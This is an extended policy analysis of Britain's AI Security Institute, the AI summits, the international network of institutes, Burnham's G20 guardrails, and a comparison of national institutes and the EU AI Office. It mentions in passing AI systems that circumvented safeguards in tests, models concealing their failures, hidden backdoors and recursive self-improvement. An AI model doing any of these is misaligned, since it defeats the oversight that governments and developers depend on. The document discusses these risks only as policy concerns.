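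On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government. This one could settle disputes that Narayan cannot, for example if the business department wants a developer's investment and the security minister wants the same developer to accept stricter tests. The Prime Minister's Office gave the committee responsibility for both unlocking AI's opportunities and managing it safely. Creating the committee brings conflicts between growth and safety to the prime minister, but does not settle which should take priority.

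The new arrangements also spread responsibility widely. Narayan, Jarvis and the DCMS minister for cyber security jointly lead the effort to find weaknesses in government systems. Shared leadership makes sense for a problem that affects every department, but in an emergency it must be clear who is in charge.

### The harms that security leaves out

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, led the criticism of the 2025 renaming. In *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Say quoted its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, who accepted that national security was "an essential duty of any government". He objected that the government had removed bias from the AI Security Institute's remit and had no clear plan to deal with it elsewhere. He said there was still a need to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

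LBC reported that critics also pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia and the Netherlands. In the best-known Dutch case, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and its risk-scoring software treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Many families fell into debt after officials demanded that they repay the benefits.

Kyle replied that other parts of his department dealt with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funded ways to reduce discrimination, and the government's work on AI assurance. Dividing the work this way is reasonable. The Dutch software was far less advanced than frontier AI, and a specialist in computer hacking would not have been the right person to check it. An institute with a hundred technical staff also cannot study every harm that AI might do.

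But a fund that helps people develop remedies does not check whether a particular system discriminates. Kyle did not say in his answer who would check frontier models for discrimination, and the department he was relying on no longer exists. If officials start using a frontier model to assess benefit claims, its biases will matter as much as those of the Dutch software did.

The government can defend its choice as a division of labour, but the duty to protect people that it appeals to extends beyond national security to everyday harms. The children in Narayan's story suffered from ordinary working conditions, which it was the inspectors' job to address. In the same speech, Narayan took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent.

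In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, worried that the UK institute would be too soft on security risks. She warned that governments were rushing frontier models into defence work even though the models had weaknesses of their own, including training data that an adversary could extract. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to these systems being approved too early, and wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships.

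Later events strengthened her argument. The announcement that renamed the institute also included a deal with Anthropic on using AI in public services. In April 2026 Jarvis asked leading AI companies to help build the country's cyber defences, according to HT World's *AI companies urged to work with UK government on national cyber defence* (2026). The government thus depends on the same firms to defend its networks and to submit their models for testing. Ministers need to know if a tester finds a serious flaw in a model, but they may not want to hear it, because the flaw could mean their own defences are unsafe.

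### Whether allies share what they find

Shared threats give governments a reason to cooperate. If testers in London discover that a widely available model can break into a common type of industrial controller, Britain loses nothing by warning Norway, and an attack on Norway's gas supply would hurt Britain too. Kyle promised in 2025 to share the institute's research with allies, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

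Security concerns can also lead a government to keep its findings secret. Intelligence agencies repair some software flaws but keep others secret, because an unrepaired flaw can let them into an adversary's computers. GCHQ has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. As AI models get better at finding flaws, governments will have to make this choice more often, and a safety institute with close ties to an intelligence agency may come under pressure to stay silent.

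International cooperation on frontier AI had a mixed record in 2026. In July, British and American officials jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and published the results. By late September, a group of heads of state had issued a joint "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, responded in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). Days before that response, Politico reported a White House request to keep new American models from British testers. Allies seem to find it easiest to share what they learn about a rival's models, but Britain most needs to know about American ones.

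## Influence over other countries

Governments can lead on AI safety to gain influence over other countries, which they need if they want allies to share their findings or rivals to accept limits. This influence mostly benefits the leading country by giving it a say in what others do. It can also help a government fulfill a duty, since no government can deal alone with a danger that crosses borders.

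Influence takes three forms. A country can shape rules that others adopt, act as a go-between for governments that distrust each other, or gain prestige among its own voters or foreign governments. These forms don't always occur together. For example, foreign institutes that run their tests on Inspect, the UK institute's free software, follow British methods, even though no leader signed an agreement to use it and few voters have heard of it.

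### Telling a wish for prestige from a wish for safety

Either a desire for prestige or worry about AI can lead a government to host a summit, so an observer has to distinguish these motives by looking at choices where they lead to different decisions. A government that mainly wants prestige has little reason to pay for dull follow-up work or join an initiative that another country started, while one that mainly wants safety should be willing to do both. A government that mainly wants safety should also be pleased when a second country sets up a safety institute, even though its own is then no longer unique.

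Most governments want both to reduce risk and to gain prestige, and a government that seeks prestige can still do useful work. Having both motives matters most when they conflict, for example when the best way to reduce a risk is to support someone else's plan.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak's summit attracted US Vice President Kamala Harris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, a Chinese vice-minister and the heads of the main AI companies. Joe Biden did not attend, and Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only other national leader from the G7 who did. Even so, 28 countries signed a joint statement on AI, and Bloomberg called it "a diplomatic coup" that American, Chinese, EU and British representatives stood together on stage.

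According to Gill, governments at the summit also agreed to test AI models, and developers agreed to submit them. An international panel would support a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, and other countries would host further summits. China signed the joint statement but was not part of the smaller group that agreed on testing.

The report and the series of summits have both continued, and the report's second edition came out in February 2026. The testing agreement has fared worse. The American government was a party to it, but in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers.

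Sunak announced the "world's first AI safety institute" a week before the summit. On the summit's opening day, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced an American one, and Harris gave a speech elsewhere on American policy. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing insensitive. A British official replied that Washington had shared its plans months earlier and that the two governments had coordinated the announcement.

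Menon's complaint was about prestige. A second institute was good for safety, particularly because its government had authority over most of the leading developers. Sunak called it "a very welcome development", but he might have said that even if he resented being upstaged. Better evidence that he cared about safety is his government's commitment, according to CFG, to keep the UK institute's annual funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. However, his behaviour at the summit suggests he may also have wanted prestige. He closed it by interviewing Elon Musk for Musk's own social media platform and, in Gill's account, asked for Musk's approval of the decision to invite China. If he wanted prestige at home, he probably didn't get it, because Gill did not expect voters to notice the summit.

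The American announcement weakened Britain's claim to be unique more than it weakened British influence. Gill suggested at the time that British influence in AI might already have peaked, but some developers later told CFG that they had chosen to work with the UK institute because it did the best work, not because it was first.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The word "safety" disappeared from the summits' titles after Bletchley, and each host chose its own emphasis.

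| Summit | What the host emphasised | Main results | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Severe risks from frontier AI | Joint statement, testing agreement, scientific report | Both signed the statement |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Company commitments, network of institutes | The US signed the ministers' statement, China did not |
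| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, AI in the public interest, sustainability | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | China signed, the US refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI and economic development | Broad declaration with voluntary initiatives | Both signed |

The Seoul summit, hosted by South Korea and Britain, stayed closest to the Bletchley agenda. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish how they would assess severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Governments made the harder promise to agree on when a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards. CFG described this as an open technical problem with a deadline, since governments were due to confirm these thresholds in Paris.

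President Emmanuel Macron wanted the Paris AI summit to show that France was a good place to build AI, and the agenda widened to include jobs, energy use and AI for public services. About 60 countries signed the final statement, which contained no risk thresholds.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, but they gave different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. The British objection was reasonable, because the statement contained little about severe risks. The objection also suited a government that wanted good relations with a new American president. The fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that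 refusing to sign put Britain's credibility on AI safety at risk.

In November 2025, three months before India hosted the New Delhi summit, Bhaumik reported that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had asked the G20 summit in Johannesburg for a "global compact on AI", despite strong American opposition to international oversight. The compact was meant to prevent misuse, but at New Delhi Indian officials put more emphasis on spreading AI's benefits, under the headings "people, planet and progress". Leading developers promised to share statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. The American delegation told the summit that it rejected global governance of AI, then signed a declaration that created no obligations.

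Britain set the agenda at one summit and shared control of it at the next. Later hosts' agendas may also have been closer to what most governments want. Before a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. A host that talks only about severe risks is therefore asking many governments to discuss an issue that they rank second or third.

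### The international network of institutes

The network of national institutes has been less visible than the summits but probably more useful to testers. Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to link their institutes, and Kenya had joined by the network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November.

The members have tested models together to find out whether different testers get the same results. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They examined its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering questions about a text. A second exercise examined how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages. A third, in 2025, covered AI agents, including the risk that they leak private information or help with fraud.

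Exercises like these help governments find out why their test results differ, which they need to know before they can rely on each other's results. If testers in Tokyo and London give the same model the same task, it might succeed 60% of the time in one city and 35% in the other. The difference might come from the translation, the wording of the instructions or the number of attempts.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name fits the members' current joint work, which is mostly working out how to measure models reliably. It also suits members that are not safety institutes, such as the US centre and the EU's AI Office.

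The network does not give its members access to unreleased models. Joint tests on open-weight models don't require a developer's permission or force any member to reveal secrets. Because China is not a member, the network cannot be used to share findings between China and the United States, the two countries that build the most advanced models. Britain and the United States conducted their July 2026 study of Kimi K3 bilaterally.

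Coordinating the network is the clearest example of Britain influencing other countries. If twenty governments eventually require testing by law, they will probably start from existing methods, which British staff will have helped write. Few people outside the field will know about this work, so it is a poor way for a government to gain prestige.

### Burnham's four guardrails

Andy Burnham began his own attempt in September 2026. On the eve of the UN General Assembly, he told reporters that Britain was "uniquely positioned to play a leadership role on AI", citing its relationships with the EU, the United States and China and the expertise of the UK institute, as described by Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. At the Labour conference soon afterwards, he promised a "new global code" on AI. The details came on 30 November, when Burnham told MPs that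 people must always keep control of AI systems and asked other governments to agree on four guardrails. In the Prime Minister's Office's account, they are:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
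- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency. Burnham offered the UK institute's expertise to other countries and promised that it would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Britain wants G20 leaders to sign the standards as a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027.

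Some of the guardrails would be more binding than others. An outsider could check whether a developer had reported an incident or let in independent experts, but nobody could easily show that a government had broken a promise to make the public confident. The list also doesn't say what should happen if the experts conclude that a developer is managing its risks badly, which is the hardest part of any such agreement.

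The offer of expertise is more concrete, and a government could accept it without waiting for a compact. For example, a country about to use a foreign model in its tax office could ask British testers to help examine the model. But the UK institute has about a hundred technical staff, so it could not do this for many countries while also testing every new frontier model.

In his plan, Burnham also asks more of other governments than Britain currently asks of developers. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. One argument for this order is that a common rule would give developers less reason to avoid Britain in particular. But other governments can reasonably ask why they should accept independent checks that Britain has not required at home.

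### The G20's earlier agreements on AI

Britain is taking over the G20, which has just agreed on something rather different. At a meeting in North Carolina in early September 2026, all the G20's members backed a set of American proposals called the Carolina Principles. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) described them as favouring innovation, existing regulators and rules about demonstrated rather than hypothetical harms. According to Rozen and Whittington, Michael Kratsios, the American technology adviser who promoted the principles, said that China had signed but did not provide a copy of the document. The principles are not binding, and leaders are due to adopt them formally in Miami.

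The same meeting issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), which covers productivity, industry and the workforce. If Burnham succeeds in Manchester, the G20 will have issued two AI compacts in little over a year.

The emphasis on demonstrated harms is the biggest obstacle, because Burnham's main worry is recursive self-improvement, and the UK institute has warned that clear evidence of it might come too late. However, the principles allow new rules for "novel" situations, and AI that builds its own successors would surely count as one. Independent checks on developers would not require a new regulator, because existing institutes could do them.

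Past presidencies suggest that Britain will be able to put its subject on the agenda. Germany used its year to highlight AI in financial services, and Argentina used its year to highlight education (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025). Japan's presidency had a more durable result in 2019, when the group adopted non-binding AI principles drawn from a text already agreed at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Burnham is starting with only four guardrails and a promise of draft standards, and has a year to turn them into a text that India, Russia and the United States will all sign.

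### Reactions

On 22 September, hours before Burnham addressed the UN, Donald Trump told the same assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. He also wrote on social media that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Both statements came before the four guardrails, so they show Trump's general position rather than a considered reply to this plan.

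Several friendly governments had acted before Britain. On 21 September the leaders of Norway, Finland and other countries published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cited AI systems that had circumvented safeguards during tests. More than 20 countries supported it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. Britain did not sign, although Burnham told the UN that Britain's G20 plan would bring together "welcome initiatives from others", including Norway's.

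British politicians criticised this choice. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* quoted Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, who called the signatories Britain's "natural allies". Jones thought the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because the UK institute had special access to American models, but he did not think this should stop Britain from signing. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, wanted a global treaty to pause work on superintelligent AI.

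Britain could not repeat the reason it had given in Paris, because this appeal was about the control of frontier models. The two likely explanations are that the government wanted credit for its own plan or that it feared annoying the United States. If it was cautious in order to keep its access to new models, the caution did not help, because the White House's request to keep them from British testers became public three days later. Britain later worked with Norway anyway, and in November the two governments issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers AI security and international governance.

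The main developers have said little publicly about the compact. Two days before announcing it, Burnham asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what governments should do. In June, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing, which is close to the guardrail on independent experts. British officials have told developers that Britain expects full visibility of new models and have threatened to legislate if it does not get it.

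Others doubt that Burnham can deliver. Judging by the prime minister's first four months, Barker (2026) suggested in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the timetable might shift dramatically. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek news site's summary of a Politico analysis, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and warnings from technology companies as obstacles. Burnham admitted that he had to be persuaded to give AI its own cabinet minister, and some better-informed colleagues mocked his surprise at how much the issue had grown.

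Politico compared the plan with Gordon Brown's G20 presidency in 2009. Brown brought leaders to London after the financial crisis, and they agreed to strengthen regulation and create the Financial Stability Board, which still coordinates financial regulation between countries. The crisis had already cost every government there a great deal of money, and the American president supported an agreement. Burnham is asking governments to act before a disaster happens, when the current American president does not want an agreement.

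### The honest-broker argument

At the UN, Burnham said Britain could be an "honest broker". He described it as America's closest ally, a friend of the EU and a country that works with China, India and Brazil, with seats on the Security Council, in the Commonwealth and in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement. The argument behind this applies to any capable country outside the two AI superpowers:

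1. The United States and China each suspect that rules the other proposes are meant to hold it back.
2. A third country gains less from favouring either side, so both can trust its draft.
3. Britain is such a country, and it has the diplomats and technical staff to write a good draft.

Conclusion: Britain would be a better broker than either superpower.

The Carolina Principles count against the first premise, since the United States proposed them and says China signed. But they were easy to sign because they were mostly about what governments should not do. American and Chinese representatives also both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi summit texts, which required little of either country. The commitments in a draft may matter more than who wrote it, and nobody has yet tried to get both countries to accept independent checks on their leading developers.

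Britain's dependence on the United States is a more serious objection, and it applies to the second premise. The UK institute needs permission to test American models, and public services need those models to find weaknesses in their own software. Carnegie Endowment (2026) said in July that it was unclear "whether and on what terms" Britain would have access to the most advanced AI. The dependence extends to trade. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes stalled talks over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, while Washington threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. The technology agreement under negotiation would also align the two countries' AI policies.

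Burnham offered to be an honest broker and announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in the same speech (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). A Chinese official could therefore doubt that Britain would ever present a draft that Washington disliked.

Britain relies on the United States, so its closeness to Washington gives China little reason to think that Britain can deliver American concessions. Burnham's supporters could reply that a broker does not have to be neutral, since the United States mediated between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978 although it was Israel's main ally. Egypt accepted this partly because an ally could persuade Israel to make concessions, but that worked because Israel relied on American support.

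The objection does not apply to a more modest kind of brokering. In 1993 Norway, which had almost no power over either side, hosted secret talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. It offered a quiet place to meet, patience and help with drafting. Britain could do the same for talks on AI, and the UK institute could also provide evidence about what the models can do. Chinese and American officials might accept a shared method for measuring whether a model can conceal its failures long before they accept a limit on building such models.

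This is an argument for a third country as broker, but not for Britain in particular. Singapore has tested models with the network, has good relations with both superpowers and depends on neither as heavily as Britain depends on the United States. The UN has a 40-member scientific panel drawn from all its regions and a forum open to every state, which next meets in New York in May 2027. China is building a rival, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it. Britain's advantages over these alternatives are its technical staff and its one-year presidency of the G20.

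### Leading a group of middle powers

Britain could instead organise other middle powers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued in October that these countries increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. The previous government had begun to do this. In April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, and insisted that this would not weaken ties with the United States, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

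The case for such a group is that its members otherwise tend to join whatever Washington proposes. The American think tank Brookings drew this lesson from Pax Silica, a US initiative on chip and AI supply chains. Japan and South Korea joined early, and the EU followed in June 2026 after France dropped its opposition. If these countries agreed on a text about testing and incidents, they could take it to the superpowers together, and Washington would find it harder to punish twenty governments than one.

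Governments other than those of the United States and China have limited influence because they control little of the technology. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to UN panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. An agreement among all other countries would therefore cover about a tenth of that computing power. It could still affect American and Chinese developers if its members made testing a condition of selling in their markets, but that would require legislation, which Britain has been avoiding.

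Leading this group would also make it harder for Britain to act as a go-between, since it would be organising one side of the negotiation. To combine the two roles, Jones proposed that Britain sign the Finnish and Norwegian appeal and then offer to negotiate with the United States over how to apply it. Washington would know Britain's position, and the other signatories would have a representative whom American officials already talk to every day.

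## Whether stated reasons explain how institutes are built

Most of the middle powers that Britain might organise already have safety institutes. Their governments gave reasons much like Britain's, but some of the institutes belong to research laboratories, others belong to economic ministries, and France's institute reports partly to the office that coordinates national defence. If a government's reasons shape its institute, it should be possible to guess from those reasons how the institute was built.

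### What each reason should produce

If stated reasons explain how institutes are built, a government that leads because of its research strength should hire scientists and have them run their own tests. One with home-grown firms should cooperate closely with industry and work on technical standards that help those firms sell abroad. A government that wants to attract investment should place its institute in an economic ministry and give it no power to punish anyone. One concerned with national security should give its institute close ties to intelligence agencies, and one that wants influence should give it a large international role.

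The institutes already described only partly fit these expectations. The US centre defends American firms abroad, as expected. Britain and Canada both cited their research as a reason to lead, but only Britain built a large team of its own.

Some of the expectations are also too easy to meet. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), an Indian comparison of policy in the United States, the EU, China and India, found that the race to innovate has led many countries to promote domestic AI. If nearly every government wants investment and hardly any institute can punish a company, the two will occur together even if neither causes the other. An international role is almost as common, because most of the institutes belong to the same network. Employing its own scientists or working with intelligence agencies reveals more about an institute, since only some do.

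### Seven governments compared

The table below gives each government's official reason beside the institute it built. Japan's reason comes from its Cabinet Office's plan to strengthen the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). South Korea's is the first article of its AI law, available in English as CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The other five come from each body's launch announcements.

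| Country | Official reason | Host body | Legal powers | Main function | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | To make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI | IPA, a technology agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency | None | Guides and testing tools for companies | Open since February 2024, now expanding |
| South Korea | To protect rights and dignity and strengthen competitiveness | ETRI, a state research laboratory | None, but the science ministry can inspect and fine companies | Research and evaluation | Open since November 2024, with a basis in law since January 2026 |
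| Singapore | To fill gaps in the science of AI safety | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | None | Research and testing | Designated in May 2024 |
| France | To study risks to national security, support regulation and evaluate models | The defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | None | Coordinating existing testing bodies | Announced in January 2025 |
| India | To make AI safe and trusted in Indian conditions | The IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission | None | Coordinating research at universities and other partners | Announced in January 2025 |
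| Australia | To keep Australians safe from malign uses of AI | The industry department | None | Monitoring, testing and sharing information | Announced in November 2025, to open in early 2026 |
| China | To cooperate with other countries on safety and development | An association of universities, laboratories and think tanks | None, but the internet regulator has wide powers | Representing China in international exchanges | Launched in February 2025 |

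None of the seven institutes can fine a company or stop a release, although their governments' reasons range from competitiveness to protection against malign uses. Those reasons therefore cannot explain why the institutes lack these powers. The explanation must be something the seven governments have in common.

The host bodies differ much more. South Korea and Singapore put their institutes in research organisations, while Japan, India and Australia used economic or technology ministries. France involved its security officials. Japan and Australia look like the clearest test of whether stated reasons explain the choice of host, because Japan wanted to be an easy country for AI developers to work in and Australia wanted protection from harm, yet both chose an economic ministry.

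### Cases that fit badly

France gave security bodies a larger role in its AI institute than its stated interest in investment and innovation would suggest. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to attract investment, and the original plan, as CFG described it in 2024, was for an evaluation centre run by the computer science institute Inria and the measurement laboratory LNE. Araujo and colleagues thought that the French interest in innovation might start a second wave of institutes that gave AI's benefits more weight. But on 31 January 2025, less than two weeks before the summit, the government announced INESIA, a national institute for evaluating and securing AI. The government gave joint control of INESIA to the economy ministry and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister. The national cybersecurity agency joined Inria and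 LNE as a member.

Someone who believes that reasons shape institutes could reply that France must also have had a security reason, which Macron did not advertise. That may be true, and the announcement did mention national security. But if the only evidence for a reason is the institute it supposedly produced, the theory can never be proved wrong. There needs to be independent evidence of the reason, such as a speech or a budget request from before the government chose the host.

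In Japan, by contrast, security bodies are prominent in the institute's formal structure but had little effect on its work. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, including the defence ministry, the police and the National Security Secretariat (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Yet the Cabinet Office admitted in April 2026 that the institute had not analysed whether models contained hidden backdoors or might have been designed to malfunction or sway people's opinions. A list of participating ministries is thus poor evidence of what an institute does.

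The same admission counts against research strength as an explanation. Japan has several national laboratories with AI safety expertise, but the Cabinet Office found that the institute could not build or run its own tests. The National Institute of Informatics made a test dataset, the electronics company NEC and others built an automated testing tool under contract, and the institute published both under its own name. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute added that civil service pay made hiring difficult. It also described itself as a "virtual organization" whose many partners had different rules for handling information and several layers of control.

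Singapore's stated reasons cannot have determined how its institute was first set up, even though they fit a research institute inside a university almost perfectly. The Digital Trust Centre opened in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, to work on technologies such as ways of sharing data without revealing it. The government made it the country's safety institute as well in 2024, and the reasons it gave then may have influenced its choice of this centre.

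India's case raises doubts about influence as a reason. Prime Minister Narendra Modi hosted a summit and proposed a global compact on AI, so one would expect an institute with a prominent international role. But the Japanese institute's July 2026 list of the network's members did not include India. The Indian institute's plans were mostly domestic. Research partners around the country would use Indian data to study problems in Indian languages and social conditions, which fits the reason its ministry gave. According to the personal site veda.ng, the only matching budget line in the parliamentary record is about 205 million rupees, or 0.2% of the IndiaAI Mission. India sought influence through its leader and its summit, and evidently did not need a large institute for that.

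The remit of Australia's institute fits the reason its minister gave. According to the blog hey.paris, the institute's early job adverts covered AI's potential to help people with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons or hacking, as well as loss of control. The blog also raises the question of what the institute could usefully test, because Australia has no frontier developers and would mostly see models after their release elsewhere. The government put the institute in the industry department, which was already responsible for AI policy. A government worried about malign uses might instead have chosen its home affairs department or its signals intelligence agency, which already advises the public on cyber security.

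A comparison of institutes alone would badly misrepresent the Chinese government's motives. Araujo and colleagues noted that an earlier Chinese AI Safety Network had little government involvement. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which succeeded it as the counterpart to foreign institutes, gives them somebody to talk to, which fits a wish for influence. This institute is weak, but the Chinese state has strong control over AI through other bodies. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could sway public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering them to the public.

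### The European Union

The EU wants AI investment too. The Cabinet Office's survey of foreign policy cites the European Commission's April 2025 plan to make Europe a world leader in AI. Europe has few frontier developers to protect, though France and Germany fought hard to protect theirs. Unlike the seven governments in the table, the EU gave its AI Office legal powers.

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, gained the power to enforce them. It can now:

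- demand documents and information from a developer
- evaluate a model itself, and require access to the model for that purpose
- order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

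A developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches the computing threshold for systemic risk, but it does not need the Commission's permission to release the model. The AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's information is insufficient or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The office has no general right to test every model before release, whereas the UK institute usually gets pre-release access by asking developers.

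In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would give relief to businesses that use AI while increasing its own control over the largest developers. Many people described the amendments as a retreat. The best-known one would delay the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. The proposal kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and it would expand the AI Office's role by making it the sole supervisor of many products that companies build on their own models.

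The office's history explains its powers better than any wish to lead on frontier safety. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, when few officials were thinking about frontier models, and negotiators added the rules for general-purpose models later. The office's main job was to enforce the Act. According to CFG, the Commission gave it the duties of a safety institute only when governments announced the international network.

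This history also left the office short of experts at first. CFG found that more than 104 days after the office launched, it had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist, whereas the British taskforce had appointed its research leaders within 81 days. Europe had legislated before hiring people who could test a model, while Britain had hired them first. According to CFG, a government that gathers information first may act too late, and one that legislates first may prepare for the wrong risks.

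### How a large market spreads rules abroad

The AI Office's powers can affect people who live outside Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. It does not require any other government to agree. In Bradford's account, it depends on five conditions:

1. The market is so large that companies will not give it up.
2. The regulator has the skill and authority to enforce its rules.
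3. The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
4. The rules apply wherever the customers are, so a company cannot escape them by moving its offices.
5. Making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making a separate one for the strict market.

The first condition largely holds for AI, since the EU has about 450 million people, many of them rich by world standards. The last is more doubtful because it depends on the rule. A developer trains a model once, so if the EU requires it to document the training and test the model for severe risks, the records and tests will also cover the model that Brazilians use. But if the EU required a model to refuse certain requests, the developer could turn on the refusals only for European users. It could also release the model late in Europe, or never. GovAI's study found that companies had sometimes done this.

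The EU's rules on testing are therefore likely to have more effect outside the EU than its rules on what users see. A British hospital may get a safer model because EU rules required the developer to assess it. But the British government has no right to read that assessment, so other countries can benefit from the EU's rules without learning much about the risks.

European rules can also spread when other governments imitate them, and of the seven, South Korea comes closest to doing this. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reports that when South Korea's institute opened, its director, Kim Myung-joo, hoped the Korean AI law would pass and be compatible with the EU's. Kim also wanted to remove obstacles for Korean firms going abroad, and a firm that sells in both Korea and the EU would rather comply with one set of rules than two.

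The resulting law resembles the European one but is milder. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* found that both laws sort AI systems into tiers and require companies to be open about their use of AI. But the Korean law bans no practices, has lower penalties and sets up bodies to promote the industry. Its safety duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes a systemic risk.

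Japan imitated less. Its 2025 AI law has no fines, although staff from its institute met the leaders of the committee writing European standards for the AI Act. Japanese exporters will have to meet those standards whatever Japan's own law requires.

### Did governments copy Britain?

Governments may have set up institutes because Britain had one. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2024 that people were already calling the spread of institutes after the Bletchley Park summit the "Bletchley effect". Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, "often with UK assistance". That count is probably too high for the early years, since CFG found in 2024 that Australia, Germany, Italy and South Korea had joined the network without announcing many details of their own plans.

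The dates fit the explanation that governments copied one another. Japan's prime minister ordered an institute in December 2023, the month after the Bletchley summit. Singapore designated its centre in the same month as the Seoul summit. In November 2024, Canada launched its institute just over a week before the network first met in San Francisco, and South Korea opened its own less than a week after that meeting. India and France announced theirs in the two weeks before the Paris summit, and the Chinese association appeared around the same time. Governments seem to like having something to announce when they meet. However, a government that wanted influence would also time its announcement for a summit, so the dates are not enough to distinguish copying from a wish for influence.

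Japan offers better evidence, because its officials wrote down what they were copying. The Cabinet Office's plan begins the Japanese institute's history with the British summit and the institutes that Britain and the United States then founded. In December 2025 a committee of the governing party urged the government to use the British institute as its benchmark, pay experts more than ordinary civil servants and consider hosting a summit. On the same day Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, "on a par with Britain". A month later METI, the economy ministry, made the same comparison in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), which contrasted the tools that British staff had built with Japan's weak staffing and budget.

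The Japanese government used Britain's headcount rather than starting from its own needs, which would presumably have meant estimating how many models it wanted to test and how many people that required. Under the Cabinet Office's timetable, the staff would grow from about 30 to 60 in the 2026 fiscal year and 100 by the 2028 fiscal year, half of Prime Minister Takaichi's target.

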